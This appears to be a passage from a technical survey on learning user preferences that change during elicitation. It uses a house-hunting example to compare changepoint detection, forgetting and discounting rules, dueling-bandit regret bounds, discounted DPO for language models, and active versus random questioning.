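*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) keeps a probability for every possible *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. For the house hunter, one run length might mean that all the answers so far reflect current preferences, and another that only the last three do.

When a new answer arrives, the system calculates how likely that answer was under each run length, using only the answers in that run. It multiplies each run length's probability by this likelihood, then splits the result between two outcomes. Either a change occurs and the run length resets to zero, or no change occurs and the run grows by one. The probability of a change is called the *hazard rate*. Finally, the system rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. It can raise an alarm when the probability of short runs passes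 a threshold. A lower threshold or a higher hazard rate gives earlier detection but more false alarms.

Because a new run starts with no information about the new preferences, this method detects a change more slowly than one that specifies in advance what a change would look like. If the prior chance of a change is again 10%, but every probability of choosing B is equally likely after a change, one choice of B raises the chance of a change to 23% and a second raises it to 52%. The three-way calculation gave 32% and 67%.

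Adams and MacKay tested their method on long series, including 4,050 measurements from drilling a well, for which they set the hazard rate to one change per 250 measurements. That interval is more than ten times the length of a 22-question session. Their method also assumes that all observations in a run come from the same distribution, whereas an answer depends on which houses the system offers. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) describes a version in which each prediction depends on an input. For the house hunter, this would mean estimating one set of weights from all the answers, another from the last ten, another from the last five, and so on, and comparing how well each predicts the next choice, although five answers give very little information about 10,700 candidate constraints.

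### Why elicitation is a hard case

Most of these methods come from settings with long streams of data, and even there detection can fail. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the reward function of a group of learning programs after 20,000 episodes. The change visibly affected their learning, but the detector detected it in only one of three runs, long after it happened.

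A house hunter gives a few dozen answers, many of them about houses of similar value. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates that when people prefer one option about 54% of the time, it takes around 1,000 independent judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting the preference. A shift from 54% to 46% is therefore practically impossible to detect in one session, though missing it does the user little harm.

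The system also uses the model it is testing to choose its questions. This can hide a change, as when both proposed houses have a garden and a quiet street, but it can also cause false alarms. As CLEO gets closer to the user's favourite house, its two proposals may get closer in value. If the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1, the slip rate rises from 19% to 41%, and accuracy falls even though the user's preferences and concentration have not changed. CUSUM can correct for this because it uses the expected error rate for each question, but the correction depends on how accurate the learned weights are.

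When the estimated weights are wrong, a solver that searches for the house with the highest estimated score tends to find houses whose scores the model overestimates. Some disappointment with the top proposal is therefore normal, even for a user whose preferences never change.

Fatigue is a third difficulty. Campigotto and colleagues mention that it increases with the number of questions, but their simulated users make errors independently, whereas real lapses probably come in runs. Suppose the house hunter is tired a fifth of the time, picks at random when tired, and slips about 11% of the time otherwise. The overall slip rate on A and B is still 19%. If the house hunter is tired for both answers in the earlier calculation or for neither, two slips in a row are 1.7 times as likely as they would be if errors were independent, and the probability of "no change" after two reversals rises from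 33% to 45%.

*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which learns what vibrations a person likes, avoids the problem by assuming that preferences stay roughly stable over its 40 questions. It also doesn't model fatigue. But it asks how confident the user is in each answer and treats more confident answers as less noisy, which could help detect a change of preference. If a confident answer has half the usual standard deviation of noise, one confident choice of B lowers the chance of "no change" to 27%, further than two ordinary choices do. Confidence ratings won't help identify answers based on a misread listing, though, because the user will be confident in those too.

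### When drift and noise fit equally well

More data doesn't always help distinguish a change of preference from a mistaken answer. One house hunter might have fixed weights of 10 for the garden pair and 8 for the metro, and pick B over A 33% of the time. Another's preferences might change at random before every question, with the metro always weighted 6 and the garden pair weighted 10 with probability 71% and 4 otherwise. This person also picks B 33% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. Every sequence of answers about these two houses is then equally likely from either person, so collecting more of these answers can't distinguish them.

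Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, show the same problem in simulated choices between gambles. They generated five datasets with very different processes, most with preferences that changed between sessions, and each gamble's overall share of choices was almost identical in all five. In one dataset, every answer was an independent random draw. Those answers could be explained well by assuming either that the person had a single fixed set of preferences and an error rate of about 35%, or that the person's preferences changed from one answer to the next.

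In real experiments too, whether people's choices look like stable preferences plus noise can depend on how researchers analyse the data. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) covers 323 experiments that compare people's choices between safe and risky options with the values they put on those options. The choices largely look like stable preferences plus noise when the analysis uses only the population's average preference, but often don't when it also uses each person's own valuation.

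Structure in the answers, above all persistence, can separate drift from noise. Suppose the house hunter picks A five times and then B five times. This sequence is about 50 times as likely under a change from 10 to 4 after the fifth answer as under a fixed tie between the houses. If the same ten answers alternate between A and B, they are less likely under the change than under the tie. The advantage in the first case is smaller in practice because the system doesn't know in advance when the change happened, but the order of the answers still carries information, which CLEO's learning step discards.

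Repeating questions helps the system estimate how often a person answers by mistake. If the user's preferences stay the same and errors are independent, two answers to the same question differ with probability $2e(1 - e)$, where $e$ is the slip rate. A slip rate of 19% gives about 30% disagreement, and the system can use the disagreement it observes to estimate $e$. More frequent disagreement between answers given further apart suggests drift. Birnbaum reanalysed an earlier experiment and found this pattern between blocks of questions in 17 of 18 participants, with statistical significance in nine. Zylberberg and colleagues found something similar within a single session of snack choices, but they had 210 choices from each person.

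Birnbaum and Wan separate changes of preference from errors by asking each question at least twice per session. They treat disagreement between those answers as error and allow preferences to change only between sessions. With 10,000 simulated sessions, this method recovered the true error rate of 10% for every dataset with changing preferences. With 20 sessions, statistical tests often failed to detect that preferences were changing.

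This method assumes that preferences stay fixed within a session, which may not hold when they drift during elicitation. Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated people whose preferences changed within sessions. The method counted the changes as errors and overestimated the error rate. Its tests of fit showed that something was wrong, but again with 10,000 sessions of data. Repeating a question in a housing search also uses up one of the few comparisons the user is willing to make.

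A reversal may also occur because a different person is answering. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives the example of people who share a music account, where an abrupt change in taste means that someone else is listening. A couple house hunting together could produce the same pattern. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that a forced choice also hides ties, refusals and cases where a person can't compare the options. A choice of B might then mean that the house hunter no longer has a preference between the two houses or now finds both unacceptable.

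None of these recent papers tests whether a system can detect a real person's change of mind from a few dozen comparisons. An explicit statement can be much stronger evidence than another comparison. Suppose the house hunter, on first choosing B, remarks that A has no study, and this remark is ten times as likely after the formula revision as under either other explanation. The chance of a revision then rises from 18% to 69%, higher than the 51% it reached after two further questions. The factor of ten is a guess, and it would be too high for people who choose first and find a reason afterwards.

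## Deciding which old answers to keep

Once a system suspects that the house hunter's preferences have changed, it has to decide how much the earlier answers still count. CLEO counts every answer equally. A small change to its learning step allows other choices, by giving each answer its own factor $c_{ij}$ between 0 and 1:

$$\min_{w,\ \xi \ge 0}\ \|w\|_1 + C \sum c_{ij}\, \xi_{ij}^2$$

A factor of 1 keeps an answer in full and a factor of 0 drops it. The usual forgetting rules differ only in how they set these factors. A *sliding window* gives the latest few answers a factor of 1 and all others 0. *Discounting* multiplies every existing factor by a number $\gamma$ below 1 each time a new answer arrives, so an answer from $k$ questions ago has a factor of $\gamma^k$. A *reset* leaves every factor at 1 until an alarm goes off, then sets the factors of earlier answers to 0.

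### What fast forgetting costs

Suppose the house hunter has chosen House A over House B ten times, then changes their mind and chooses B every time. The learned gap between the houses is still $g = (n - m)/(n + m)$, as in the first section, but $n$ and $m$ are now the total factors of the answers for A and for B. With equal factors, B takes the lead after 11 new answers. With a discount of 0.8, it takes the lead after three, when the ten old answers total 2.29 and the three new ones total 2.44. That makes $g$ only −0.03, but the solver recommends whichever house is ahead.

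This speed also makes the system more likely to misjudge users who haven't changed. If the weights are still 10 and 6, the user picks B by mistake 19% of the time, and several mistakes in a row can put B ahead in the system's estimate. If the weights are 10 and 8, the user makes this mistake 33% of the time.

| Rule | New answers before B leads | Chance that B wrongly leads after 21 answers, weights 10 and 6 | The same, weights 10 and 8 |
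|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 11 | 0.05% | 5% |
| Discount of 0.9 | 5 | 0.3% | 8% |
| Discount of 0.8 | 3 | 2% | 14% |
| Window of five answers | 3 | 5% | 20% |

If a learner keeps every answer, its chance of a wrong ranking keeps falling as answers accumulate, but with a window or a discount that chance levels off. A discount of 0.8 gives answers weights of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, from newest to oldest. These weights add up to 5, so the learner never has more than five answers' worth of evidence, however long the session lasts.

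The discount makes fewer mistakes than the window because older answers still count a little, but it adapts slightly more slowly after a long history. If the user had chosen A fifty times instead of ten, the discounted learner would need a fourth choice of B before switching.

These figures are for a single pair of houses, which is the easiest case. Picking out one conjunction from CLEO's 10,700 candidates takes at least fourteen answers even if the user makes no mistakes, which is more than a window of five can hold. A system could avoid this limit by using all the answers to decide which constraints matter and only the recent ones to set their weights, but that would fail if a constraint had gained a condition.

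Resetting loses no information until the alarm goes off, but a false alarm then discards everything the system has learned. With the faster of the two cumulative-sum tests in the previous section, this would happen in almost half of all 22-question sessions with a stable user. After a true alarm, the system also has to decide which answers came before the change, because the alarm comes several questions after it. Dropping every answer up to the alarm would waste the ones that set it off. The last question at which the cumulative sum was zero gives an estimate of when the change happened.

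### Comparisons that a change leaves intact

All of these rules judge an answer by its age, but a change in one constraint doesn't make every old answer stale. The utility gap between two houses is a sum with one term for each soft constraint:

$$f(A) - f(B) = \sum_j w_j\,\big(\psi_j(A) - \psi_j(B)\big)$$

If both houses satisfy constraint $j$, or neither does, its term is zero whatever the weight is. The comparison is then as informative about the other weights as it was before the change, so the system can keep it.

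Suppose the garden pair has fallen from 10 to 4, the metro is still worth 6 and a garage is worth 5. The house hunter gave these four answers before the change:

| Chosen house | Rejected house | Gap before | Gap now | Keep the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garden pair and metro | garden pair | 6 | 6 | yes |
| metro | garage | 1 | 1 | yes |
| garden pair | metro | 4 | −2 | no |
| metro and garage | garden pair | 1 | 7 | yes, if the system knows that the weight fell |

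In the last row, only the rejected house has the garden pair, so a fall in the pair's weight strengthens the case for the old choice. A system that knows whether a weight rose or fell can keep such answers too.

Revising a formula affects old comparisons in much the same way. Adding a study to the requirement makes an old comparison stale only if exactly one of the two houses has the garden and the quiet street but no study. With the even mix of houses assumed earlier, about 17 of 22 random comparisons would remain usable after this revision, and about 14 after a change in the weight of the garden pair, while a window of five would have kept only five.

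Answers to the comparisons CLEO chooses would be kept less often than answers to random ones. When a user has only two constraints, most of CLEO's comparisons trade one off against the other, so a change in either affects nearly every answer.

A bigger difficulty is identifying which constraint changed. A sudden choice of B over A could mean that the garden pair lost weight or that the metro gained some. A cautious system could drop every comparison in which the houses differ on either constraint, but that would leave only about 7 of 22 random comparisons. Selective keeping would also preserve outdated answers if the weights of unrelated attributes shift together, as in the job-choice experiments, because answers about the metro and the garage would become outdated along with those about the garden.

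### An alarm and a fresh search

Campigotto extended BC-EMO in 2010 to handle preference drift, and knew of no earlier interactive method designed for it. BC-EMO searches for the best trade-off between several numerical objectives. In each round it shows the user five or ten candidate solutions, learns a value function from the user's preferences between them, and uses it to breed the next generations of candidates.

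The extended version gives each training example a cost, which works like the factor $c_{ij}$ and starts at 1. When a new batch of examples arrives, the system checks how well the current model predicts it. If accuracy has fallen by $x$ since the previous batch, the system multiplies the costs of all earlier examples by

$$c(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \le 0.1 \\ 1 - x & \text{if } 0.1 < x < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } x \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

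A fall from 90% to 60% therefore multiplies the old examples' weights by 0.7. In the example of the two houses, ten old answers would then count as seven, and B would take the lead after eight new answers instead of 11. The effect is sharper at the upper threshold, where a fall of 0.49 leaves the old examples at about half their weight and a fall of 0.5 removes them. Campigotto justifies the cut-off by saying that such a large fall indicates a radical change of preference.

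The alarm also restarts the search. BC-EMO's candidates gather around the user's old favourite, so the system replaces them with random ones. It chooses the settings of its learning method using only the latest batch. If the resulting model still gets less than half of that batch right, the system drops all earlier examples and searches for a while without using any preferences, so the next round of questions covers the full range of trade-offs.

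Campigotto tested this with the simulated user mentioned earlier, who switches between five value functions. The benchmark problem had two objectives, whose best trade-offs lie in several disconnected regions. The user changed after generations 300, 600, 900 and 1,200, with a round of questions every hundred generations. The test compared plain BC-EMO, a version that trained only on the latest batch, and the extended version. The results are medians over 500 runs. The error is the percentage distance from the solution the search finds when the true value function guides it.

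Plain BC-EMO handled the first change but got worse with each later one. With ten examples per round, the version that used only the latest batch also recovered from the first change, but then failed to track the user's later preferences. Its error stayed above 30% between generations 900 and 1,200, rose further after the fourth change, and then dropped to zero within three rounds. The extended version didn't fully recover from the second change in the three rounds available, but with ten examples per round it was within 1% of the best solution two rounds after each of the third and fourth changes.

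The latest-batch version had no stale answers, yet it spent 300 generations far from what the user wanted, so stale answers can't have been the whole problem. Campigotto attributes plain BC-EMO's poor results to a lack of diversity in the candidates, and the same explanation fits here. If so, the restart may have contributed more to the extended version's success than the discounting did, but no version in the test used only one of the two. CLEO doesn't need this kind of restart because its solver searches all the houses afresh in every round, although its current weights still determine which houses it proposes.

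Campigotto also mentions, without giving figures, that dropping earlier examples worked better than discounting them by a fixed factor. That result may be specific to this test, in which the simulated user seems to have made no mistakes. The thesis lists inconsistent answers among the features of a realistic benchmark, but its description of the drift experiment includes no answer noise. This matters because, as the table above shows, the only drawback of a short memory when the user makes no mistakes is that it contains fewer answers.

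Noise would also trigger the alarm. Suppose each round consisted of ten comparisons like A against B, with a slip rate of 19%. Even with a stable user and a perfect model, accuracy would fall by more than 0.1 from one round to the next about 19% of the time, and the following round would then start with a discount and a random set of candidates. The experiment had no stable user, so it didn't measure how much harm false alarms would do.

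### When the alarm depends on which objectives matter

Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, built on BC-EMO but detected preference changes differently. Their system works out which of 4, 10 or 20 possible objectives the user cares about and optimises only those, its *active* objectives. In each of nine interactions, the simulated user ranks five solutions. The system uses the latest ranking to detect which objectives seem relevant, and if any of them isn't already active, it infers that preferences have changed.

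The user cared about two objectives at first, and their preferences changed once, at the third interaction. The researchers varied the severity of the change from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. At 0.25, the user responded to a blend of 75% of an objective they had cared about and 25% of one they hadn't. At 1, the two objectives had swapped roles. The system followed one of three reset rules: keep all rankings, use only the latest one, or keep them all until an alarm and then start again from the latest one.

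Using only the latest ranking gave the worst results at every severity, as one would expect when five solutions are the only evidence. Resetting after an alarm held up best as the changes became more severe.

This alarm misses some of the most common changes because it goes off only when something new starts to matter. If the garden pair falls from 10 to 4, it still matters to the house hunter, so the set of relevant constraints is the same and the alarm doesn't go off. It doesn't go off even if the house hunter stops caring about the garden altogether, because only the metro remains, and it was already active.

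It can also trigger when the user's preferences have not changed. The system's active set may initially lack one of the user's objectives. When the system first detects that objective, it treats the discovery as a change of preference and discards the earlier rankings. In the terms used earlier, this is a disclosure, and the old rankings are still true.

At severity 0, where preferences do not change, Shavarani and colleagues report a significant difference between resetting after an alarm and keeping everything. The two rules are identical until an alarm goes off, so there must have been false alarms. They describe the gap as narrowing with severity, until resetting "even outperforms" keeping everything in early interactions at 0.75. This suggests that keeping everything was ahead when preferences were stable. But they also report in the same passage that resetting led to better final solutions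 in all scenarios, including severity 0. Both can be true if resetting pulled ahead late in the session. In that case, it helped users whose preferences had never changed, and part of its advantage does not come from discarding stale answers.

The authors suggest that the system could do better by keeping only the earlier rankings that agree with the user's current preferences. It wouldn't need to identify which constraint changed. But if the system infers the current preferences from a few mistaken answers, it will keep the old answers that agree with the mistake.

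### Forgetting only where predictions fail

PEARL, the system from the previous section that chooses language-model responses, forgets in a more targeted way. It describes each combination of user and response by a vector $g$ of 128 learned features, and keeps a matrix $A^{-1}$ that records how uncertain it is about each direction in this space. Its uncertainty about a response is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{g^{\top} A^{-1} g}$$

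Each rating reduces the uncertainty along $g$. In standard methods of this type the uncertainty can only shrink, so a system that has become sure of something stops exploring it, even if the user has since changed. When a rating $r$ is further from the prediction $\hat r$ than usual, PEARL adds some uncertainty back:

$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r - \hat r)^2\, g g^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the correction, and a cap keeps the uncertainty from exceeding its level before any data. PEARL adds uncertainty only along the features of the response that caused the surprise, whereas the random walk described earlier adds it to every weight before every question. If the house hunter turned down a house with a garden on a quiet street, a system like this would increase its uncertainty about the garden and the street, but not about the garage.

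Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy compare uniform forgetting with forgetting only in the directions that changed. If a change affects $s$ out of $d$ directions and the system is about equally certain of them all, uniform forgetting has to add $d/s$ times as much total uncertainty to have the same effect on the affected directions. With 128 features and about five affected, it adds about 25 times as much.

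They compared several kinds of forgetting after reversing the ratings of half of the 1,500 users:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Full restart when average error is high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without the added uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Discount of 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Discount of 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Window of 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Window of 200 interactions | 0.544 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

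The windows did barely better than chance, but they seem to have pooled all the users, so even the longest held less than one interaction per user on average. This result therefore isn't good evidence against giving each user their own window. The full restart is a fairer comparison, and selective forgetting beat it by 0.02.

The experiment also tests a different kind of partial change from the house hunter's. Some users reversed all their preferences and the others kept all of theirs. The argument about directions, and the paper's example of someone who starts to prefer longer answers but still wants them accurate, concern a person who changes in only one respect. PEARL's features depend on the user as well as the response, so it can separate people who have changed from people who haven't. It is still unclear how well it can separate the preferences that one person has changed from those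 they have kept.

PEARL applies forgetting only to its confidence, which influences what it shows next. It learns its predictions from up to 2,000 of the most recent ratings, without selecting among them as the factors $c_{ij}$ do. Some of these ratings are stale, and PEARL relies on exploration to collect better ones.

That takes time, and the figures in the table come after ten passes through the same interactions. After a single pass, which is closer to a session with a real person, PEARL's lead over always showing the response with the highest predicted rating was 0.004, small enough to be chance. When only a quarter of users had their ratings reversed, it was behind by 0.013, and with three quarters it was ahead by 0.047. In another test, the ratings of three quarters of the users reversed gradually over three passes and then stayed fixed. PEARL ended at 0.641, compared with 0.605 for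 always showing the top prediction. Without the added uncertainty it reached 0.639, so nearly all of the gain came from exploring more when errors were high rather than from selective forgetting.

### What the theory guarantees

Researchers have also looked for forgetting rules that provably work. Most of this theory concerns *dueling bandits*, problems in which a program repeatedly picks two of $K$ options and observes which one wins.

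The program's *regret* measures how much it loses by not always showing the best option. When preferences change, it matters what one means by "best". *ANACONDA* (2022) gives the example of two options, one of which always wins in the first half of a session and always loses in the second. A program that shows the first option throughout has almost no regret compared with any single fixed option, since either of them would have been right half the time. For the house hunter this would mean that a system could go on recommending House A long after they had switched to B and still look faultless. *Dynamic regret* therefore compares each choice with the option that is best at that moment:

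$$\text{dynamic regret} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \big(q_t(x_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) + \big(q_t(y_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) \Big]$$

The program shows options $x_t$ and $y_t$ in round $t$, and $q_t(x)$ is the probability that the best option of that round would beat option $x$.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proved the first bounds of this kind. Their program keeps a score for each of the $K$ options and chooses high-scoring options more often. After each round it also adds a small share of the total score to every option, so an option that has been losing for a long time can still recover if preferences change. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret after $T$ rounds with $S$ switches is at most $\sqrt{SKT}$ if $S$ is known in advance and used to set the learning rate. Otherwise the bound is $S\sqrt{KT}$,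 which is twice as large when there are four switches.

Nobody knows in advance how often a house hunter will change their mind, so later work tried to avoid needing that number. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, achieved $\sqrt{\tilde L K T}$ without knowing it. Their $\tilde L$ also counts only *significant* shifts, which occur when no option has stayed good enough to keep showing throughout. If a user's favourite keeps alternating between two nearly equal houses, these changes may not count, because the program can safely keep showing either one.

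This result holds only if preferences are well ordered in two respects. When A ranks above B and B above C, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. A's margin over C also can't exceed the sum of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. Suk and Agarwal prove that without these conditions there are cases with no significant shift in which every program has a regret of at least $T/8$. In their example, preferences flip at random in each round between two opposite rankings of three options. The middle option is always nearly as good as the best, but every comparison looks like a coin toss, so the program can't identify the middle option.

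CLEO's noise model meets both conditions. A larger utility gap always makes the user more likely to choose the better house, and each extra point of gap raises that likelihood by less than the one before. The more favourable bound therefore applies to a user who answers this way, even if the weights change.

*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) drops the ordering conditions by defining the best option as the one most likely to beat an option picked at random. With significant shifts redefined to match, the best possible bound is $\tilde L^{1/3} K^{1/3} T^{2/3}$, and the paper's algorithm achieves it without knowing the number of significant shifts in advance. Allowing preferences that form cycles makes this bound grow faster with $T$ than the other bound.

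Other bounds measure the total amount of change instead of counting switches. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) has one for a recommender system that is roughly proportional to

$$H P_T + \frac{T}{\sqrt{H}}$$

where $P_T$ is the total change in preferences and $H$ behaves like the length of the system's memory. A long memory makes the first part large because it contains stale data, and a short one makes the second part large because it contains little data. The two balance when $H$ is about $(T/P_T)^{2/3}$, so if preferences change eight times as much, the memory should be a quarter as long.

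None of these bounds guarantees anything for a session with one house hunter. The program can't lose more than one half per round, so the regret over 22 comparisons is at most 11. With only ten houses and no significant shift, $\sqrt{KT}$ is already about 15, before the constants and logarithms. Bringing the bound down to a tenth of a point per round would take about 1,000 comparisons. The theory also treats each house as a separate option, whereas CLEO uses what it learns about one garden to score every other house with a garden. The trade-off between stale data and too little data still applies, as does the result that a program can do well without knowing how many changes to expect.

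### Old preferences in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same decision with far more data. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to make the one people preferred more likely and the other less likely. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that both DPO and the older method, which first trains a separate reward model, assume that preferences are stable. A comparison from three years ago therefore counts as much as one from last week.

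In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) modified DPO to discount older comparisons. Their method, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss on each comparison by $\gamma^{T - t - 1}$, where $t$ is the time step of the comparison and $T$ is the present. In one experiment, they trained a version of Llama 2 on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One automatic judge supplied the preferences before a certain step, and a second judge supplied the rest. When the change came late and the judges differed on most of the preferences, NS-DPO predicted the current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. When they differed on up to 70% of the preferences, the two methods did about equally well.

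The researchers also simulated gradual drift by blending survey answers from the United States into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO's accuracy was above 60%, while methods without a discount reached around 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn how preferences had changed, made no meaningful difference.

With stable preferences, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO, so forgetting seems to have done no harm here. This doesn't contradict the earlier table, because NS-DPO had much more data. Each time step had about 100 comparisons, and a discount of 0.95 per step leaves the equivalent of 20 steps, or 2,000 comparisons. The house hunter's system, with a discount of 0.8 per answer, is left with the equivalent of five answers.

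In a smaller simulation, a sliding window eventually did as well as the discount but needed more training steps. Final accuracy was also similar for any discount between 0.5 and 0.9, which suggests that the exact value matters little when there is plenty of data. But in another of the language-model experiments, the researchers calculated the discount from the time of the change. Their formula gives 0.76 for a change at step 81 of 100 and 0.91 for one at step 51. A real system wouldn't know when the change happened, so the experiment shows how well a well-chosen discount can work but not how to choose one in practice.

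Son and colleagues also prove a bound on the trained model's loss, assuming a simplified class of models and a known limit on how far preferences can move. The bound shrinks with the number of comparisons $n$ as $n^{-1/4}$, while standard bounds for stable preferences shrink as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times when preferences are stable.

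Dropping old comparisons from the data doesn't by itself remove their effect on a model that has already learned from them. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used DPO to train models on helpfulness and harmlessness, one after the other, in both orders. Training on the second objective weakened the first without erasing it. Accuracy on the first was still 61.4% in one order and 55.4% in the other, both above the neutral baseline. The pattern was different for verbosity and coherence. A developer who wants a model to stop following an outdated preference may therefore have to train against it or go back to an earlier version of the model. Discarding an old answer is easier in CLEO, which refits its weights from the answers in every round, so an answer with a factor of 0 has no influence on the new weights.

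## Choosing questions when preferences may have changed

Old answers affect both the weights a system learns and the questions it asks next. In *active learning*, the system asks the question it estimates will be most informative. This reduces the number of questions needed when preferences are stable, but when preferences change, it can lead the system to skip the questions that would reveal the change.

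### Why a confident system stops asking

A common measure of how much a question teaches is its *information gain*:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the average uncertainty that answer noise would still leave if the weights $w$ were known. Asking about a near tie therefore provides almost no information if the weights involved are already known, even though the answer is hard to predict.

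Suppose a system that assumes fixed weights has compared House A with House B 20 times. It estimates the gap at 4 points with a variance of about 2, so asking again would gain about 0.03 bits. It estimates the weight of a garage at 0 with a variance of 25, so comparing two houses that differ only in a garage would gain 0.32 bits. With 10,700 candidate constraints, the system is nearly always more uncertain about something other than A and B. If the weight of the garden in the first pair then falls from 10 to 4, the system may not detect the change for a long time.

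A system that assumes preferences follow a random walk returns to old questions. With $\varepsilon = 1$, each question about something else adds 2 to the variance of the gap between A and B. After ten such questions, the information gain from asking about A and B again rises from 0.03 to 0.25 bits.

Simpler rules also ask less often about preferences that seem settled. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) samples pairs in proportion to the variance of the answer. If a user prefers one option 90% of the time, that pair gets about a third as many comparisons as an evenly split pair. Žliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2011), in *Active learning with evolving streaming data*, point out that a learner which asks only about its most uncertain cases will miss changes elsewhere. For example, a system that is sure the house hunter would never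 take a flat downtown won't propose one, so it can't learn that they have become more open to it.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy looked for this effect in PEARL's data. Among users whose ratings they had reversed, prediction errors on helpfulness, factuality and fluency were largest for the people who cared most about those qualities, and further training didn't remove the pattern. They attribute it to the system's confidence about qualities it had learned well. The test may also explain part of the pattern, because reversing ratings makes a bigger change for people who already cared a lot.

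A standard remedy is to add a bonus for uncertainty and pick the option with the highest $\hat r + \alpha\sigma$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted rating and $\sigma$ its uncertainty. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that no fixed $\alpha$ is best for both stable and changing users, since a large one wastes choices on stable users and a small one delays recovery after a change. The trade-off is plausible, but their proof for stable users treats an upper bound on the loss from exploring as a lower bound. If $\sigma$ is the same for every option, for example, the bonus doesn't change the choice and causes no loss. PEARL replaces $\alpha$ with a number proportional to its recent prediction errors for the user, so it explores more when its predictions have been poor.

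### Active learning against random questions

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tests how much a change of preference harms active learning. Its motivating case is deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. The paper describes a study in which people answered 60 such comparisons a day for ten days, and many gave the patients' features noticeably different weights from one day to the next.

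The experiment itself used simulated people. Each one scored options by a weighted sum of features, with weights drawn at random between −1 and 1, and answered up to 50 comparisons without error. The weights changed once, after about 10, 20 or 30 comparisons, in one of four ways:

- The person kept only the feature that had mattered most.
- The person kept only one feature, chosen at random.
- The person had cared about one feature and began to care about all of them.
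- The person switched to entirely new random weights.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing questions. One picked pairs at random, one picked the pair closest to a tie under the current weights, and a Bayesian method picked the pair with the highest information gain. All three fitted the same kind of model to all the answers so far. The researchers measured how well that model predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons, averaged over 50 simulated people.

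Before the change, both active methods were more accurate than random questions. Their accuracy afterwards depended on the timing of the change and the number of features. With five features and an early change to the single most important one, the Bayesian method was again more accurate than random questions within ten comparisons, while the near-tie method took longer. After later changes, both recovered more slowly and less completely. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, they did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes worse.

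The size of the change mattered too. When people narrowed their attention to four features instead of one, both active methods kept their advantage. Both methods recovered worst when people switched to new random weights. After that switch, neither did better than random questions with ten features. With five features, the Bayesian method still outperformed random questions within 20 comparisons.

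According to Keswani and colleagues, this happens because the active methods depend on earlier answers. After a small change, the old weights are still roughly right, so questions chosen using them are still useful. After a large change, the system keeps asking questions suited to learning the person's former preferences. Random questions avoid this problem because they don't depend on the old weights.

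All the methods also gave every old answer full weight, which probably slowed their recovery. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving older answers less weight, so that recent ones determine the next question, but they didn't test this. Nothing in the simulation is specific to moral choices, so the result should also apply to housing, which has far more than ten attributes.

In simulations where noise affected only the answers, the Bayesian method kept its advantage. When the simulated people used slightly different weights for every comparison, active learning rarely did better than random questions. Active learning can therefore cope with a house hunter who occasionally gives a wrong answer, but it helps much less with one whose preferences keep fluctuating.

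### Checking old preferences

The simplest way to check whether a preference has changed is to ask an old question again. If every fifth question is a repeat, a session of 22 comparisons contains four checks. Three soft constraints form three pairs, so the system can check each pair about once.

One check can't reliably show whether the weights have changed, because the chance of choosing B is 19% with the old weights and 67% after the fall. The kidney study repeated six comparisons every day, and on some of them people departed from their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time.

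A question with a more predictable answer gives fewer false alarms but misses more changes. Suppose two houses are identical except that one has a garden and a quiet street. With a weight of 10, the user picks the other house only about 1% of the time, so a single such choice is strong evidence that the weight has changed. But if the weight has dropped to 4, the user still picks the house with the garden 81% of the time, so the check usually misses the change.

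Varying attributes that seem irrelevant, as CLEO does, requires no extra questions until an answer is surprising and the system has to work out which attribute caused it. If the learned constraints use three of the 40 conditions, 37 others could be responsible, and singling one out takes at least six answers even from a user who makes no mistakes. This method also never tests the attributes in the learned constraints, such as the garden.

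Random selection also checks those, and it helped PREFER's simulated user recover after a shift. But most randomly selected houses are poor ones, and a user learns little from seeing them.

### Showing options the user might want

A more selective way to add variety is to suggest options that could become the best if the person stated one more preference, as the student housing website does. Pu, Viappiani and Faltings (2006), in *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions*, argue that people mention a new preference only when they can see that it would make a difference.

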